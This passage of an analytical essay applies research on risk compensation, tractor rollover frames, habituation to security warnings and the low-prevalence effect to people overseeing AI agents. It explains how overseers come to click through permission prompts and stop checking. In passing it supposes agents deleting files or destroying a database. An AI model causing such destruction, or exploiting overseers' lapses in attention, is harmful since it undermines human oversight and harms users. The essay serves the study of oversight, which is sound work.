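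Wilde's critics have also made mistakes with denominators. One rebuttal to his comparison cites a 60% fall in the American death rate between 1964 and 1990, but that is the fall per mile. The rate per person fell by about a quarter, which is much smaller but still evidence against a constant rate.

### Whether people can sense small risks

The psychologist Frank McKenna objected in the 1980s that people can't regulate a risk they can't perceive. In the United States in 1996, there was one road death for about every 59 million miles driven. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that is one death in about 4,900 years of driving. If a new device cut the death rate by 10%, it would be one in about 5,400 years. No driver could notice that change from experience, let alone correct for it exactly.

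Wilde replied that drivers don't need to know the probability of dying, because they react to near misses, moments of fright and other people's accidents, all much more common than deaths. He also argued that across a population, some people's overestimates of risk may cancel out others' underestimates. An experiment Taylor published in 1964 gives this reply some support. He measured changes in drivers' skin that accompany tension, and found that they occurred at about the same rate per minute on very different roads. Drivers seemed to choose their speed to keep their tension at a level they could tolerate.

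Taylor's result suggests that drivers regulate how much danger they feel. Their actual risk stays constant only if that feeling tracks the danger, and sometimes it can't. Steel beams in car doors make a side impact less deadly without changing how often a driver gets a fright. Drivers' errors don't cancel out either, because nearly everyone who has never heard of the beams will underestimate their benefit. McKenna's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that drivers fully compensate for protection they can't see or rarely test. It leaves open whether they do so for more noticeable changes, such as better brakes.

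### Whether accident data refute the theory

Leonard Evans, a physicist who studied traffic safety at General Motors, compared the theory with many kinds of accident data in 1986 and found all of them incompatible with it. He accepted that road users can cancel a safety benefit completely, but found that they seldom do. O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, called the theory "almost entirely lacking in empirical support" and accused Wilde of citing evidence selectively. They wrote that he had cited an article claiming that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, but had left out the many studies that found fewer driver deaths in such cars.

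Wilde answered that studies of this kind count the wrong thing. Deaths per mile, or deaths among the drivers of one type of car, can fall while the population's total stays the same. In the debate with Robertson and Pless, he also argued that when engineers make one place safer, accidents may move to another. His warning about narrow studies is fair, but it is hard to know how much a study should include. In its most extreme form, the argument is that motorcyclists protected by a helmet law might return to their previous level of risk by taking up skydiving.

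Counting all accidental deaths together accounts for displacement, in which people reduce risk in one activity but take more in another. Among Canadian children and adolescents, the death rate from unintentional injury stayed around 40 per 100,000 in each decade from 1920 to 1980, which might have looked like homeostasis at the time. The rate then fell to between 15 and 20. Between 1962 and 1996, deaths from six causes all fell by roughly similar proportions, including a 47% fall in deaths from poisoning. If families had been moving their risks from one activity to another, deaths from some causes should have risen.

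The poisoning figure also bears on Wilde's claim that childproof medicine bottles had failed because parents became careless about where they kept them. Other causes of death fell about as much, so the Canadian figures can't show that the bottles saved those children, but they make it hard to argue that parents' carelessness cancelled all the progress of the period.

### The unmeasured target

Almost any record of accidents can be made to fit the theory, because nobody observes the target level of risk directly. If deaths per head fall by half, a supporter can say that the target has fallen, and if they stay constant, that it has stayed constant. The mathematician Frank Haight thought the theory's incoherent formulation was a sufficient argument against it.

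A defender can answer that researchers can observe the four advantages and disadvantages that set the target level of risk, and so predict which way it should move before they look at the accidents. Wilde noted that road deaths tend to fall in recessions. He argued that time is worth less when there is little work, while a repair bill is harder to pay, and that both lower the target. His prediction could have failed, so this part of the theory is testable. But deaths may also fall because people drive less in a recession, and because young people and lorry drivers may cut back most.

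This defence also supports only the claim that people's motives affect how much care they take, which most of Wilde's critics could accept. To test complete compensation, a researcher would have to hold the four costs and benefits steady, introduce a safeguard, wait for people to get used to it, and see whether the risk returned to its old level. The first three years in Munich came close to that design, but nobody knew how many accidents the brakes would have prevented if the drivers had kept driving as before.

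### Tests in driving simulators

A simulator lets researchers control the danger and count crashes without anyone getting hurt. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory* (1996), suggested that simulator tests had given conflicting results because people can't restore their old level of risk if nothing they do within the task can cancel the change in danger. They therefore simulated a drive in which participants could cancel it. Participants overcompensated on some driving behaviours, changing them by more than the change in danger called for.

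Hoyes and colleagues counted this as support for Wilde. It shows that people can make large adjustments when the task allows them to, but the theory, read strictly, predicts that risk will return to its target level, whereas the drivers overshot on some behaviours. To know whether total risk returned to its old level, we would need to add up the effects of everything the drivers did.

In a 1994 simulator test, Jackson and Blackman varied the speed limit, the fine for speeding and the cost of an accident. With a higher limit or a lower fine, participants drove faster but did not have significantly more accidents. When accidents cost more, participants had far fewer of them without driving more slowly. Wilde predicted both results, and the second resembles what happened when the Munich drivers began paying for repairs. The lack of a significant rise in accidents is weaker support, since a small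 experiment can easily miss one. Participants in a simulator also risk only a score or a payment, and they may treat a risk to their lives differently.

Police records suggest that people also differ in whether they adjust at all. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) used a year of national data from Israel on speeding tickets and three car safety systems. Cars with these systems had more speeding tickets overall, but once the researchers accounted for parking tickets as a sign of a general tendency to break rules, the link appeared only among cars that also had parking tickets. The study can't show that the systems made anyone speed, because it covers a single year and doesn't follow drivers from one car to the next. If the link does reflect adjustment, the people who adjusted were mostly those who already tended to break rules. Wilde's theory allows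 people to have different targets, but it predicts that all of them will adjust when they notice that they are safer.

### What survives, and what applies to an overseer

The studies Vrolix reviewed show that people adjust to some safeguards. They may sometimes adjust completely, as the Munich taxi drivers may have done, but the long-term falls in deaths per head make it very unlikely that they always do. Premise 4 therefore needs separate evidence for each safeguard and each group of people.

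Wilde's claim about incentives has held up better. He distrusted fines for particular offences because a driver who stops speeding can still take risks in other ways. He preferred to reward people for having no accidents, which gives them a reason to be careful in everything they do. In 1987, Fox, Hopkins and Anger described such a scheme at two American open-pit mines. Miners earned stamps they could exchange for goods when they and their work group had no injuries that led to lost working time. They lost stamps for injuries, equipment damage and failing to report accidents. Lost working days and accident costs fell steeply, and the improvement lasted for years. Some miners may have hidden injuries to protect their group's stamps, despite the penalty.

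These arguments are hard to apply to AI agents because Wilde's driver is usually in the car that crashes, while an overseer may be nowhere near the harm. If an agent deletes files belonging to the programmer overseeing it, Wilde's model fits her fairly well. If it miscalculates a customer's refund, she is affected only through a complaint, a reprimand or her conscience. Wilde's theory then implies that she will accept more risk than the customer would, because carelessness harms her less.

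The prediction of complete compensation does not carry over to a safeguard that protects only the customer. Such a safeguard hardly changes the overseer's own risk, so she has little lost risk to restore. She may still check less, because the safeguard gives her an excuse to stop doing something tedious. But Wilde's model does not link how much less she checks to how much protection the safeguard adds, so her reduced checking could offset almost none of that protection or well over 100% of it.

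An overseer may also lack the feedback that drivers get from hearing about accidents, because faults she never notices can't correct her idea of the danger. In the simplified formula, if she comes to perceive half the actual risk, *k* is 0.5, and the same target allows twice as much actual risk. She would not be returning to a level she had chosen, because she would not know what level she had reached. Accountability could give her a reason to check more, as paying for repairs apparently gave the Munich drivers a reason to drive more carefully, but only for faults that someone traces back to her.

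## What farm machinery injuries show about experience

Most of the road studies measured how drivers responded to new equipment. Farm research is closer to an overseer's situation, because farmers may use the same kinds of machine for decades, often alone, and choose most of their own precautions. In Ireland, 74% of people working in agriculture, forestry and fishing are self-employed, compared with 17% of all workers. *Risk Taking and Accidents on Irish Farms* (Watson, Kenny and colleagues, 2017) analysed a survey of 836 self-employed men who farmed without regular employees. About 27% did not routinely get help with difficult jobs, and about 12% did not routinely use machinery guards, such as the cover on the power take-off, the spinning shaft that drives equipment attached to a tractor.

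### Two predictions about familiarity

Farm safety researchers disagree about whether long use of a machine makes people more or less careful. Caffaro, Roccato and colleagues (2018) describe both views in *Falls from Agricultural Machinery*. Elkind argued in 2008 that people who know a machine well become overconfident, pay less attention and start to ignore safety rules. Rogers, Lamson and Rousseau argued in 2000 that people who are often exposed to a hazard become more aware of it, and so follow the rules more closely. Elkind's view matches premises 1 and 2 of the pessimistic argument, that familiarity lowers perceived risk and that people who perceive less risk take less care. The second view is close to the rival argument, that experience teaches people where the danger lies.

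Caffaro and colleagues tested both predictions on a simple task, getting down from a tractor. Safety guidance tells operators to climb down backwards, keep three points of contact with the machine and never jump. Many farmers get down so often that they no longer think about it, and falls are common. In an earlier study by Merryweather, Pate and Vemparala, 58% of the operators interviewed had slipped and fallen while getting off a tractor.

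The researchers surveyed 286 regular users of farm machinery at an exhibition in north-western Italy in March 2016. Each person chose between two pictures of an operator climbing down, one facing forwards and one facing backwards, and said how often they jumped from the last step. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0, for someone who climbed down backwards and never jumped, to 1, for someone who faced forwards and always jumped. The average score was 0.41. Participants also reported their weekly hours, their years of farm work, and any falls from a vehicle in the past 12 months. Falls counted as accidents if they caused an injury and as near misses otherwise.

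Caffaro and colleagues then fitted a path model, which is a set of linked regressions. Operators who worked longer hours dismounted less safely, while those with more experience dismounted more safely, after allowing for hours. Unsafe dismounting predicted more near misses, which in turn predicted more accidents. These links were about as strong for the 102 operators who worked alone as for the other 184.

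The result only slightly favours Rogers and colleagues' prediction. Hours and experience together explained 4% of the variation in how unsafely people dismounted (*R*² = 0.04). The other 96% came from things the model left out, such as habit, temperament, the height of the step and errors in people's answers.

### Checking the figure for experience

The paper's own table of correlations does not fit its conclusion about experience. It gives the correlation between experience and unsafe dismounting as +0.05, so that experienced operators were, if anything, slightly less safe before any adjustment. Experienced operators also worked longer hours, which could hide a protective effect. We can check whether it does. Let *a* be the correlation between experience and unsafe dismounting, *b* the correlation between hours and unsafe dismounting (0.15), and *c* the correlation between hours and experience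 (0.42). Then

adjusted effect of experience = (*a* − *bc*) / (1 − *c*²).

The table compares the printed value of *a* with the same value after a change of sign.

| Value of *a* | Adjusted effect of experience | Variation explained by hours and experience |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05, as printed | −0.02 | 2% |
| −0.05 | −0.14 | 4% |

Only the negative value gives the 4% that the paper reports, and only the negative value would be statistically significant in a sample of this size. A missing minus sign in the table is therefore the most likely explanation, though another error could have caused the mismatch. If the printed figure is right, experience made almost no difference.

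Even the larger effect is small. An operator one standard deviation above the average in experience would score about 0.05 lower on the scale from 0 to 1. This difference in experience is hard to convert into years because the experience variable averages 1.58, which can't be a plain count of years among people with an average age of 45.

The study is also weak evidence on whether experienced operators fell less often. Experience had a correlation of −0.05 with accidents and +0.10 with near misses, and neither was statistically significant. The averages imply only about a dozen injuries in the sample, too few to detect a modest effect. Because everyone answered only once, the order of events is unclear. Some people may have started climbing down backwards because they had fallen.

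### Experience and injuries

Evidence from Iowa links experience to injuries more directly. In *Risk Factors for Machinery-related Injury among Iowa Farmers*, Sprince, Park and colleagues (2002) screened 6,999 farmers and compared 205 who had needed medical advice or treatment for a machinery injury in the previous year with 473 uninjured farmers. Farmers with less experience had 1.79 times the odds of a machinery injury, with a 95% interval from 1.14 to 2.79. According to the Agricultural Health Study's *Risk Factors for Injury from Livestock and Farm Machinery*, a summary of the same research for farmers, the dividing line was 25 years of farm work, and the estimate allows for age and weekly hours. This is the best evidence here that experience protects people, but it compares very long experience with everything shorter, so it can't show whether a farmer gets safer between the first year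 and the fifth.

Experienced farmers in the Irish survey also said that they worked more safely and intended to keep doing so, according to an earlier analysis that Watson and colleagues describe. That comparison did not adjust for age or type of farm. How often people use machinery may matter too. Caffaro (2018) found that part-time farmers held more unsafe beliefs than full-time farmers only if they used machinery occasionally, so regular use may keep people's beliefs about the machines realistic.

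### Hours, age and survivorship

Experienced farmers differ from beginners in other ways that affect injuries, most obviously in their hours of exposure. Pickett, Hagel and colleagues (2010), in *Determinants of agricultural injury*, followed 5,038 people on 2,169 farms in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan for two years, during which 370 of them reported 450 injuries. Risk was lowest for people who did no farm work, higher for part-time workers and highest for full-time workers. People who spend more time near machines have more chances to get hurt, even if they handle them as well as others do.

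More injuries per person can therefore go with fewer injuries per hour. A farmer who works 60 hours a week and has one and a half times as many injuries as a neighbour who works 30 has a quarter fewer injuries per hour. Watson and colleagues cite research across many kinds of work in which people who worked shorter weeks had a higher risk per hour. This could be because they were new to the work or out of practice, or because employers gave short shifts to people in more dangerous jobs.

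The same problem affects a figure that seems to support Elkind. Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health's *Tractor Overturns* warns farmers that experienced operators account for 80% of deaths in tractor overturns. If experienced operators do 90% of the driving, a novice is more than twice as likely as an experienced operator to die in an hour of driving, but if they do 70%, the experienced operator's risk is about 1.7 times the novice's. We can't tell whether experience raises or lowers the risk without knowing how much of the driving each group does.

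Age is harder to separate from experience. Few farmers under 40 have done farm work for more than 25 years, so the Iowa comparison depends mostly on older farmers, some of whom started late. Older people may be more cautious for reasons unrelated to machines, but they may also be physically less able to avoid injury. Iowa farmers who wore a hearing aid had more than four times the odds of a machinery injury. They may have missed warning sounds, or years of working with noisy machinery may have both damaged their hearing and given them more chances to get hurt. In the second case, long experience would have made them worse at noticing danger, however much they knew about it.

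A survey of working farmers is also subject to survivorship bias, because it leaves out those who have died, retired hurt or given up. Suppose 20 of 100 new farmers are reckless and 80 are careful, and each year 10% of the reckless ones and 1% of the careful ones leave farming. After 25 years, the reckless share has fallen from 20% to about 2%, so the experienced group looks much safer even though no individual farmer has become more careful.

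Some farmers do learn, however. About half of the Irish farmers who had an accident said they changed something on the farm afterwards. These changes also make risk-taking harder to study, because a farmer who got hurt by working without a guard may have fitted one before being surveyed. To separate learning from survivorship, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first season, record their hours, and find out why some left.

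### Care that causes injuries

Caffaro and colleagues suggest that operators learn about a machine by inspecting and maintaining it, and then make better decisions about its dangers. *Operational safety practices as determinants of machinery-related injury on Saskatchewan farms* (Narasimhan, Peng and colleagues, 2010) complicates this explanation. It compared 2,390 farms and found that those using few safety devices had 1.94 times the injury rate. But farms with low scores for routine maintenance had 0.54 times the injury rate, so less maintenance went with fewer injuries.

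Narasimhan and colleagues offer two explanations. Maintenance may itself be dangerous, or farms with modern machines may need less of it and so have fewer injuries. Other evidence makes the first explanation plausible. Narasimhan reviewed 41 cases in which a machine had caught someone in *Machinery-Related Operational Factors as Determinants of Injury on Canadian Prarie Farms*. Adjusting machines in the field and servicing the driveline were among the most common tasks at the time. In *Machinery-related injuries*, a study of one American farming region, 20% of the injuries happened while people were adjusting a machine and 17% while they were repairing one.

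These findings don't mean that neglected machines are safe. The comparison between farms covers a single year and doesn't account for every difference between them. It does show that a precaution can expose people to danger as well as protect them, and that a conscientious farmer may get hurt while taking one. Someone who used hours of maintenance to measure care would expect farms with more maintenance to have fewer injuries, the opposite of what Narasimhan and colleagues found.

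Farmers may also be cautious about one hazard and relaxed about another. Irwin and Poots, in *Investigation of UK farmer go / no-go decisions*, asked 148 farmers in the United Kingdom and Ireland whether they would use a tractor in each of 12 situations. Most would not work with a missing shield on the power take-off shaft. Some had a relative or colleague injured by a shaft, and others remembered safety videos. But most would drive with a faulty handbrake, and many said that a tractor hardly needs one. When a warning light failed or fluid leaked, farmers often worried more about damage to the tractor than about their own safety. The situations were imagined, and farmers may be less careful in practice. Still, knowing how the shaft injures people seems to have made farmers wary of it, and they can learn that from a video without ever having used one.

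### What happened when rollover frames became compulsory

Tractors are top-heavy, and a driver whose tractor rolls over can end up underneath it. A rollover frame is a strong bar or cab that keeps a space clear around the seat. Sweden required frames on new tractors starting in July 1959, and on any tractor that an employee drove starting in 1965. Farmers objected strongly, but inspectors enforced the rules. The figures below come from *Sweden's Thirty-year Experience with Tractor Rollovers* (Springfeldt, Thorson and Lee, 1998).

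| Period | Tractors with a frame | Rollover deaths per year | Deaths per 100,000 tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1960 | 6% | 25 | 15 |
| 1966–1970 | 49% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 1976–1980 | 80% | 4 | 1.4 |
| 1986–1990 | 93% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If drivers had offset the frames' protection by taking more risks, deaths should have fallen by less than we would expect from the spread of frames. The share of tractors without a frame fell from 94% to 7%. Even if frames prevented every death on the tractors that had them, this would have cut the death rate by only about 93%. The rate fell by about 99%, more than frames alone could explain, so the offset was roughly −7%.

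The negative figure doesn't prove that drivers became more careful. Newer tractors had a lower centre of gravity, more drivers had training, and fields and farm roads may have become safer. Many of the tractors were also reserve machines that their owners drove for about 100 hours a year instead of 500, which lowers deaths per tractor. Counting deaths per farmer avoids that last problem. Springfeldt and Thorson report 12 deaths per 100,000 Swedish farmers in 1961 and 1 in 1981 in *Mitigation of Personal Injuries Caused by Overturning of Farming Tractors*. The other improvements may hide some extra risk-taking by drivers who relied on the frames, but not enough to cancel the frames' benefit.

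Reported non-fatal rollover injuries fell from about 19 a year in 1957–1964 to about 5 a year in 1984–1990. If drivers with frames had rolled over more often, these injuries should have risen, because many of the drivers would have been hurt but survived. Part of the fall is because the figures leave out forestry after 1971, and farmers may not report minor injuries. The records also don't count rollovers that hurt nobody, so those may have become more common.

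Other countries had similar results. *Narrow-Track Agricultural Tractors* (Pessina, Facchinetti and Giordano, 2016) reports that Norway's rate of fatal rollovers fell from 24 per 100,000 tractors in the 1960s to 4 per 100,000 in 1979–1986. According to SafeHabitus, a European farm safety project, rollovers killed about 200 people a year in Germany until 1970, and the number fell by well over 90% after frames became compulsory.

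Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation help explain why drivers offset so little of this protection by driving less carefully. They can see the frame and are free to take more risks, but they have little reason to. A frame doesn't help a tractor grip a slope or finish a field sooner, and rolling over inside one is still frightening and expensive. Experienced drivers also had years to get used to their frames, so Wilde's objection that short studies end before people have adjusted doesn't apply to the Swedish record.

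### Frames that drivers leave folded

Drivers can still lose a frame's protection by folding it down. Tractors for vineyards and orchards often have a folding frame so that they can pass under branches, and the driver is supposed to raise it again afterwards. Rondelli, Casazza and Martelli (2018), in *Tractor rollover fatalities, analyzing accident scenario*, examined reports of 205 rollover deaths in Italy from 2002 to 2012. In 32 cases the frame was folded down, and in another 7 someone had removed it. A further 37 people died on tractors with the frame in place. The frame was therefore folded or missing in about half of the 76 deaths on tractors known to have come with one. In 8 of the 32 cases with a folded frame, the tractor was travelling on a farm or a public road, where the driver had no need to fold it.

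Pessina and colleagues collected news reports of Italian accidents from 2008 to 2014. In fatal overturns of tractors with a folding frame at the front, the frame was down 63% of the time. The share of all drivers who leave it down may be much lower, because drivers who roll over with the frame up mostly survive and so aren't counted. If a raised frame prevents 90% of deaths, rollovers with the frame down would cause 64% of the deaths even if they made up only 15% of all rollovers. The figures show that folding a frame is dangerous, but not how common it is or whether experienced drivers do it more than beginners.

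Farmers leave frames folded mainly because raising them is slow and tiring. The driver may have to stop several times a day and lift a bar that can weigh tens of kilograms. Pessina and colleagues measured the effort on 19 new tractors. At the grip height specified in an international test standard, all 19 needed more force than the standard allows, and 12 needed more than about 250 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 25 kilograms. Seat belts are unpopular for a similar reason. One farmer told Irwin and Poots that belts were frustrating for someone who gets in and out regularly. Without a belt, a driver can fall out of the space that the frame protects. Rondelli and colleagues found no record that any of the 205 victims wore one.

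Folding down a frame to save effort differs from risk compensation, in which the safeguard still works but people take more risks because they feel protected. A farmer who leaves the frame down has given up the protection and may drive as before. The two are easy to confuse in accident totals. If a fifth of drivers left their frames down and nobody drove any differently, about a fifth of the expected benefit would disappear, and the formula would show an offset of 20%. Wilde's theory can accommodate both cases, because it includes the drawbacks of safe behaviour among people's motives, but they call for different remedies. A frame that is easier to raise might help a driver who leaves it folded, but a stronger one wouldn't.

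Vigoroso, Caffaro and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Tractor Safety*, tested such a design. They added a rod and a gas spring to a folding frame and asked 93 young men to raise and lower both this frame and an ordinary one on a mock tractor. The men found the new version quicker and less tiring. All of them could work it alone, while some needed a technician's help with the ordinary frame. The trial didn't observe farmers in their vineyards, so we don't know how many would keep an easier frame upright. Users of AI agents who switch off permission prompts may have a similar motive, since a prompt also interrupts the work.

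### From tractors to AI agents

None of these studies measured how farmers' sense of danger changed as they gained experience, so they leave premise 1 open. Experience may well affect common and rare dangers differently. A farmer who jumps from a tractor will probably slip sooner or later, and will feel it at once. But only about one operator in ten overturns a tractor in a lifetime, according to the Great Plains Center for Agricultural Health. The other nine could leave the rollover frame folded for their whole careers without being hurt, and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that raising it wasted effort.

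The evidence gives little support to premise 2 as an account of what experience does. Experienced farmers either reported slightly more care than beginners or did not differ from them significantly. The clearest lapses in care had more to do with equipment that was tiring to use than with feeling safe. Whether less care leads to more harm, as premise 3 claims, depends on which precaution people drop. Leaving a safety frame folded removes nearly all of its protection, but people who spend less time servicing machines may get hurt less.

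Even the modest benefit of experience may not carry over to overseers, because farmers have better reasons and better chances to learn. Farmers, like Wilde's drivers, usually bear the harm themselves, while an overseer may not. Most of a tractor's dangers are also visible and stable. A farmer can see a steep bank, and an unguarded shaft will catch a sleeve the same way next year, but an agent's faults may be hard to see and may change over time.

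"Years of farming" also combines several kinds of experience, and an overseer may have one without the others. A farmer with 30 years behind her knows the work, the machine and many of the ways it can injure her, so the studies can't show which of these kept her safe. She also drives the tractor herself, while an overseer watches an agent do the work and can stop paying attention without the work stopping or an accident happening right away.

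## Why repeated safe experience lowers attention

Risk compensation theory suggests that an overseer may respond to a safeguard's protection by putting in less effort. But her attention can also drift without a safeguard. She may have stopped responding to a prompt she has seen hundreds of times, she may overlook faults because they are rare, or she may have concluded from a long run of successes that checking isn't worth her time. The remedy depends on the cause. A prompt that changes its appearance may restore attention lost to repetition, but it doesn't give an overseer a reason to check if she has decided that checking isn't worthwhile.

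### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of the signal on first exposure, compares later signals with it, and responds less the more closely they match. This happens unconsciously, so a person can habituate to a warning that she still believes. In brain scans by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

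In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed this decline over five consecutive days, scanning 15 people's brains and tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, for three seconds at a time, among pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. On average, people's eyes paused on a warning 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a fall of 19%.

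Time away from the warnings restored some attention. Within a day, each repeat of a warning drew about a quarter of a pause less than the one before, so the fourth showing drew about 0.76 fewer pauses than the first. About 0.37 pauses, roughly half the loss, returned overnight. The eye-tracking data suggest that this recovery shrank as the week went on, but the brain scans did not confirm it. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the decline within a day by about a third.

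People who look less at a warning may still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked apps from an app store that they believed was independent of the researchers. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They had passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit for breaking them too often. They saw about five lists a day, and about a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission.

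At the start, the students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing refused 76%. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline.

None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty, but this can't fully explain why refusals fell. Giving the warnings new colours or animations kept refusals 21 percentage points higher, even though these changes gave no information about whether an app was safe. In a survey at the end, students also rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. They still thought the permissions were dangerous but had become less likely to act on that belief. Refusals also fell, though by less, among students who saw changing warnings, either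 because they learned that the warnings were empty or because they paid less attention to them.

Habituation can also spread from one message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who habituate to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. It also reports that making them look or work differently reduces the effect. An agent that asks permission to list the files in a folder may therefore weaken the user's response when it later asks to delete them, because a user who has stopped reading the prompts may not notice that the text is different. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed.

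Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful with AI agents over time and clicked through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were under pressure to deliver. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, and a tool that treats it as evidence of what the user wants could grant the agent permissions that nobody chose to give.

### When faults are rare

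Even an overseer who reads every prompt may miss a fault if faults are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-ray images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, as Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" end each search a little sooner, until they stop too early to find the target.

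Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, people missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. With corrections, the miss rate rose only from 4% to 10%, which was not statistically significant. Ten people in each group are too few to show that the effect had disappeared, but many of the misses were clearly slips that a second chance could fix. Users have no such chance at a permission prompt if the command runs as soon as they approve it.

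Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty key presses are a less likely explanation for their errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the everyday work of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the cases they read showed cancer. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in everyday work.

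Besides the rarity of cancer, the two settings differed in that the later session was openly an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But people may concentrate harder when they know researchers are scoring them. A comparison that varied only the rarity of cancer would be hard to run, since specialists would notice at once if half their patients had it.

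Work experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) asked 24 people with at least a year's experience of screening identity cards, and 54 people without it, to compare 100 pairs of photographs. Both groups accepted more fake cards when 10% of the cards were fake than when half were. With so few professionals, the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience, but two further experiments using video led to the same conclusion. Giving people time to reconsider has not helped in this kind of task either. When fakes are rare, people seem to demand stronger evidence before calling a card fake, so they wrongly reject fewer genuine cards but accept more fake ones.

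People also seem to neglect particular kinds of target that rarely appear, so an average fault rate can hide the problem. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap. An overseer could similarly catch the small coding errors an agent makes every day but miss its once-a-year attempt to delete a database.

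Adding more people doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled the judgements of people who labelled items for AI systems, which usually reduced errors. But in one task where only 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding judgements did not help because the majority was usually wrong about them.

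We don't yet know how strongly the effect applies to overseers who never learn what they missed. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of the displays contained a target. People told after each answer whether they were right missed more targets when targets were rare. People without this feedback did not reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking something. But Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback and still found many more misses when only 2% of pictures contained a target, so feedback may matter less when targets are very rare.

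Fewer faults can get through in total even when overseers miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's miss rates, people would miss 35 targets in a thousand pictures that contained 500, but only 3 in a thousand that contained 10. Had they stayed as accurate with the rare targets, they would have missed 0.7 of the 10, so the higher miss rate offsets only about 7% of the expected reduction in misses. To cancel an improvement in an AI agent, the share of faults that the overseer misses would have to rise by the same factor as the number of faults falls.

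### Learning from a run of successes

An overseer may also check less because she has drawn a reasonable conclusion from experience. In a simple version of this decision, she checks an action if

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the action is faulty, *L* is the loss that a check would avoid if it is, and *C* is the cost of checking. Unlike Lijo's earlier formula, which gives the best number of minutes to spend, this rule only tells her whether to check.

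Suppose she begins with a uniform prior, meaning that she considers every fault rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *n* faultless actions, the weight she gives to a fault rate *q* is proportional to (1 − *q*)^*n*, because that is the chance that an agent with that rate would produce such a run. Averaging over all the possible rates gives

*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2).

The overseer's estimate of the chance that the next action has a fault is 1/2 at the start, 1/12 after ten faultless actions and 1/102 (just under 1%) after a hundred. If a check takes one minute and saves 60 minutes when there is a fault, she should check while her estimate is above 1/60, and stop after 58 faultless actions. If she would notice later faults without checking, for example because they crash a test, she keeps learning after she stops. After 100 faultless actions, a check would save her only 0.6 minutes on average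 and still take a minute.

Her decision to stop checking may be entirely rational. If the agent's true fault rate is 0.5%, each check takes one minute and saves only 0.3 minutes on average. If the agent were much worse, she would probably have found out, since an agent with a 5% fault rate has only about a 5% chance of completing 58 actions without a fault. Her calculation doesn't involve any safeguard, and she is no more willing to accept a loss than before. A uniform prior is also cautious when the agent is good, because it treats a fault rate of 90% as just as likely as one of 1%. Someone who expected few faults from the beginning would stop checking sooner.

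The same reasoning fails when faults go unnoticed. Suppose only one fault in five comes to light unless somebody checks. After a hundred unchecked actions without visible trouble, an overseer should then estimate the fault rate at about 5/102, or 4.9%, rather than 1/102. At that rate, a one-minute check that finds the fault would save 2.9 minutes on average, so an overseer who has stopped checking is wrong to believe she is saving time.

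An update causes a different error when the overseer treats the old and new versions as one agent, because the old record hides the change. Suppose the agent has completed 100 faultless actions, and a new version then makes one fault in its first 20. If the overseer counts all 120 actions, her estimate is 2/122, or 1.64%, which is just below the threshold of 1/60, so she would still not check even though she has just seen a fault. If she counts only the new version, her estimate is 2/22, or 9.1%. Some of the old record may still be relevant, so the best estimate probably lies in between.

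Rare, very damaging faults are a problem because a hundred actions reveal little about them. Suppose an agent destroys important data once in every 2,000 actions, and each fault wastes 10,000 minutes. The expected loss is then five minutes per action, so a one-minute check that prevents it is worthwhile. But about 95% of overseers will see no such fault in their first hundred actions. Under the rule, they should still keep checking, because the threshold for a loss of that size is one in 10,000. They go wrong if they apply the threshold that suits ordinary mistakes, or if they take the absence of disasters so far as evidence that disasters don't happen.

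### Why unchecked work can't correct the overseer

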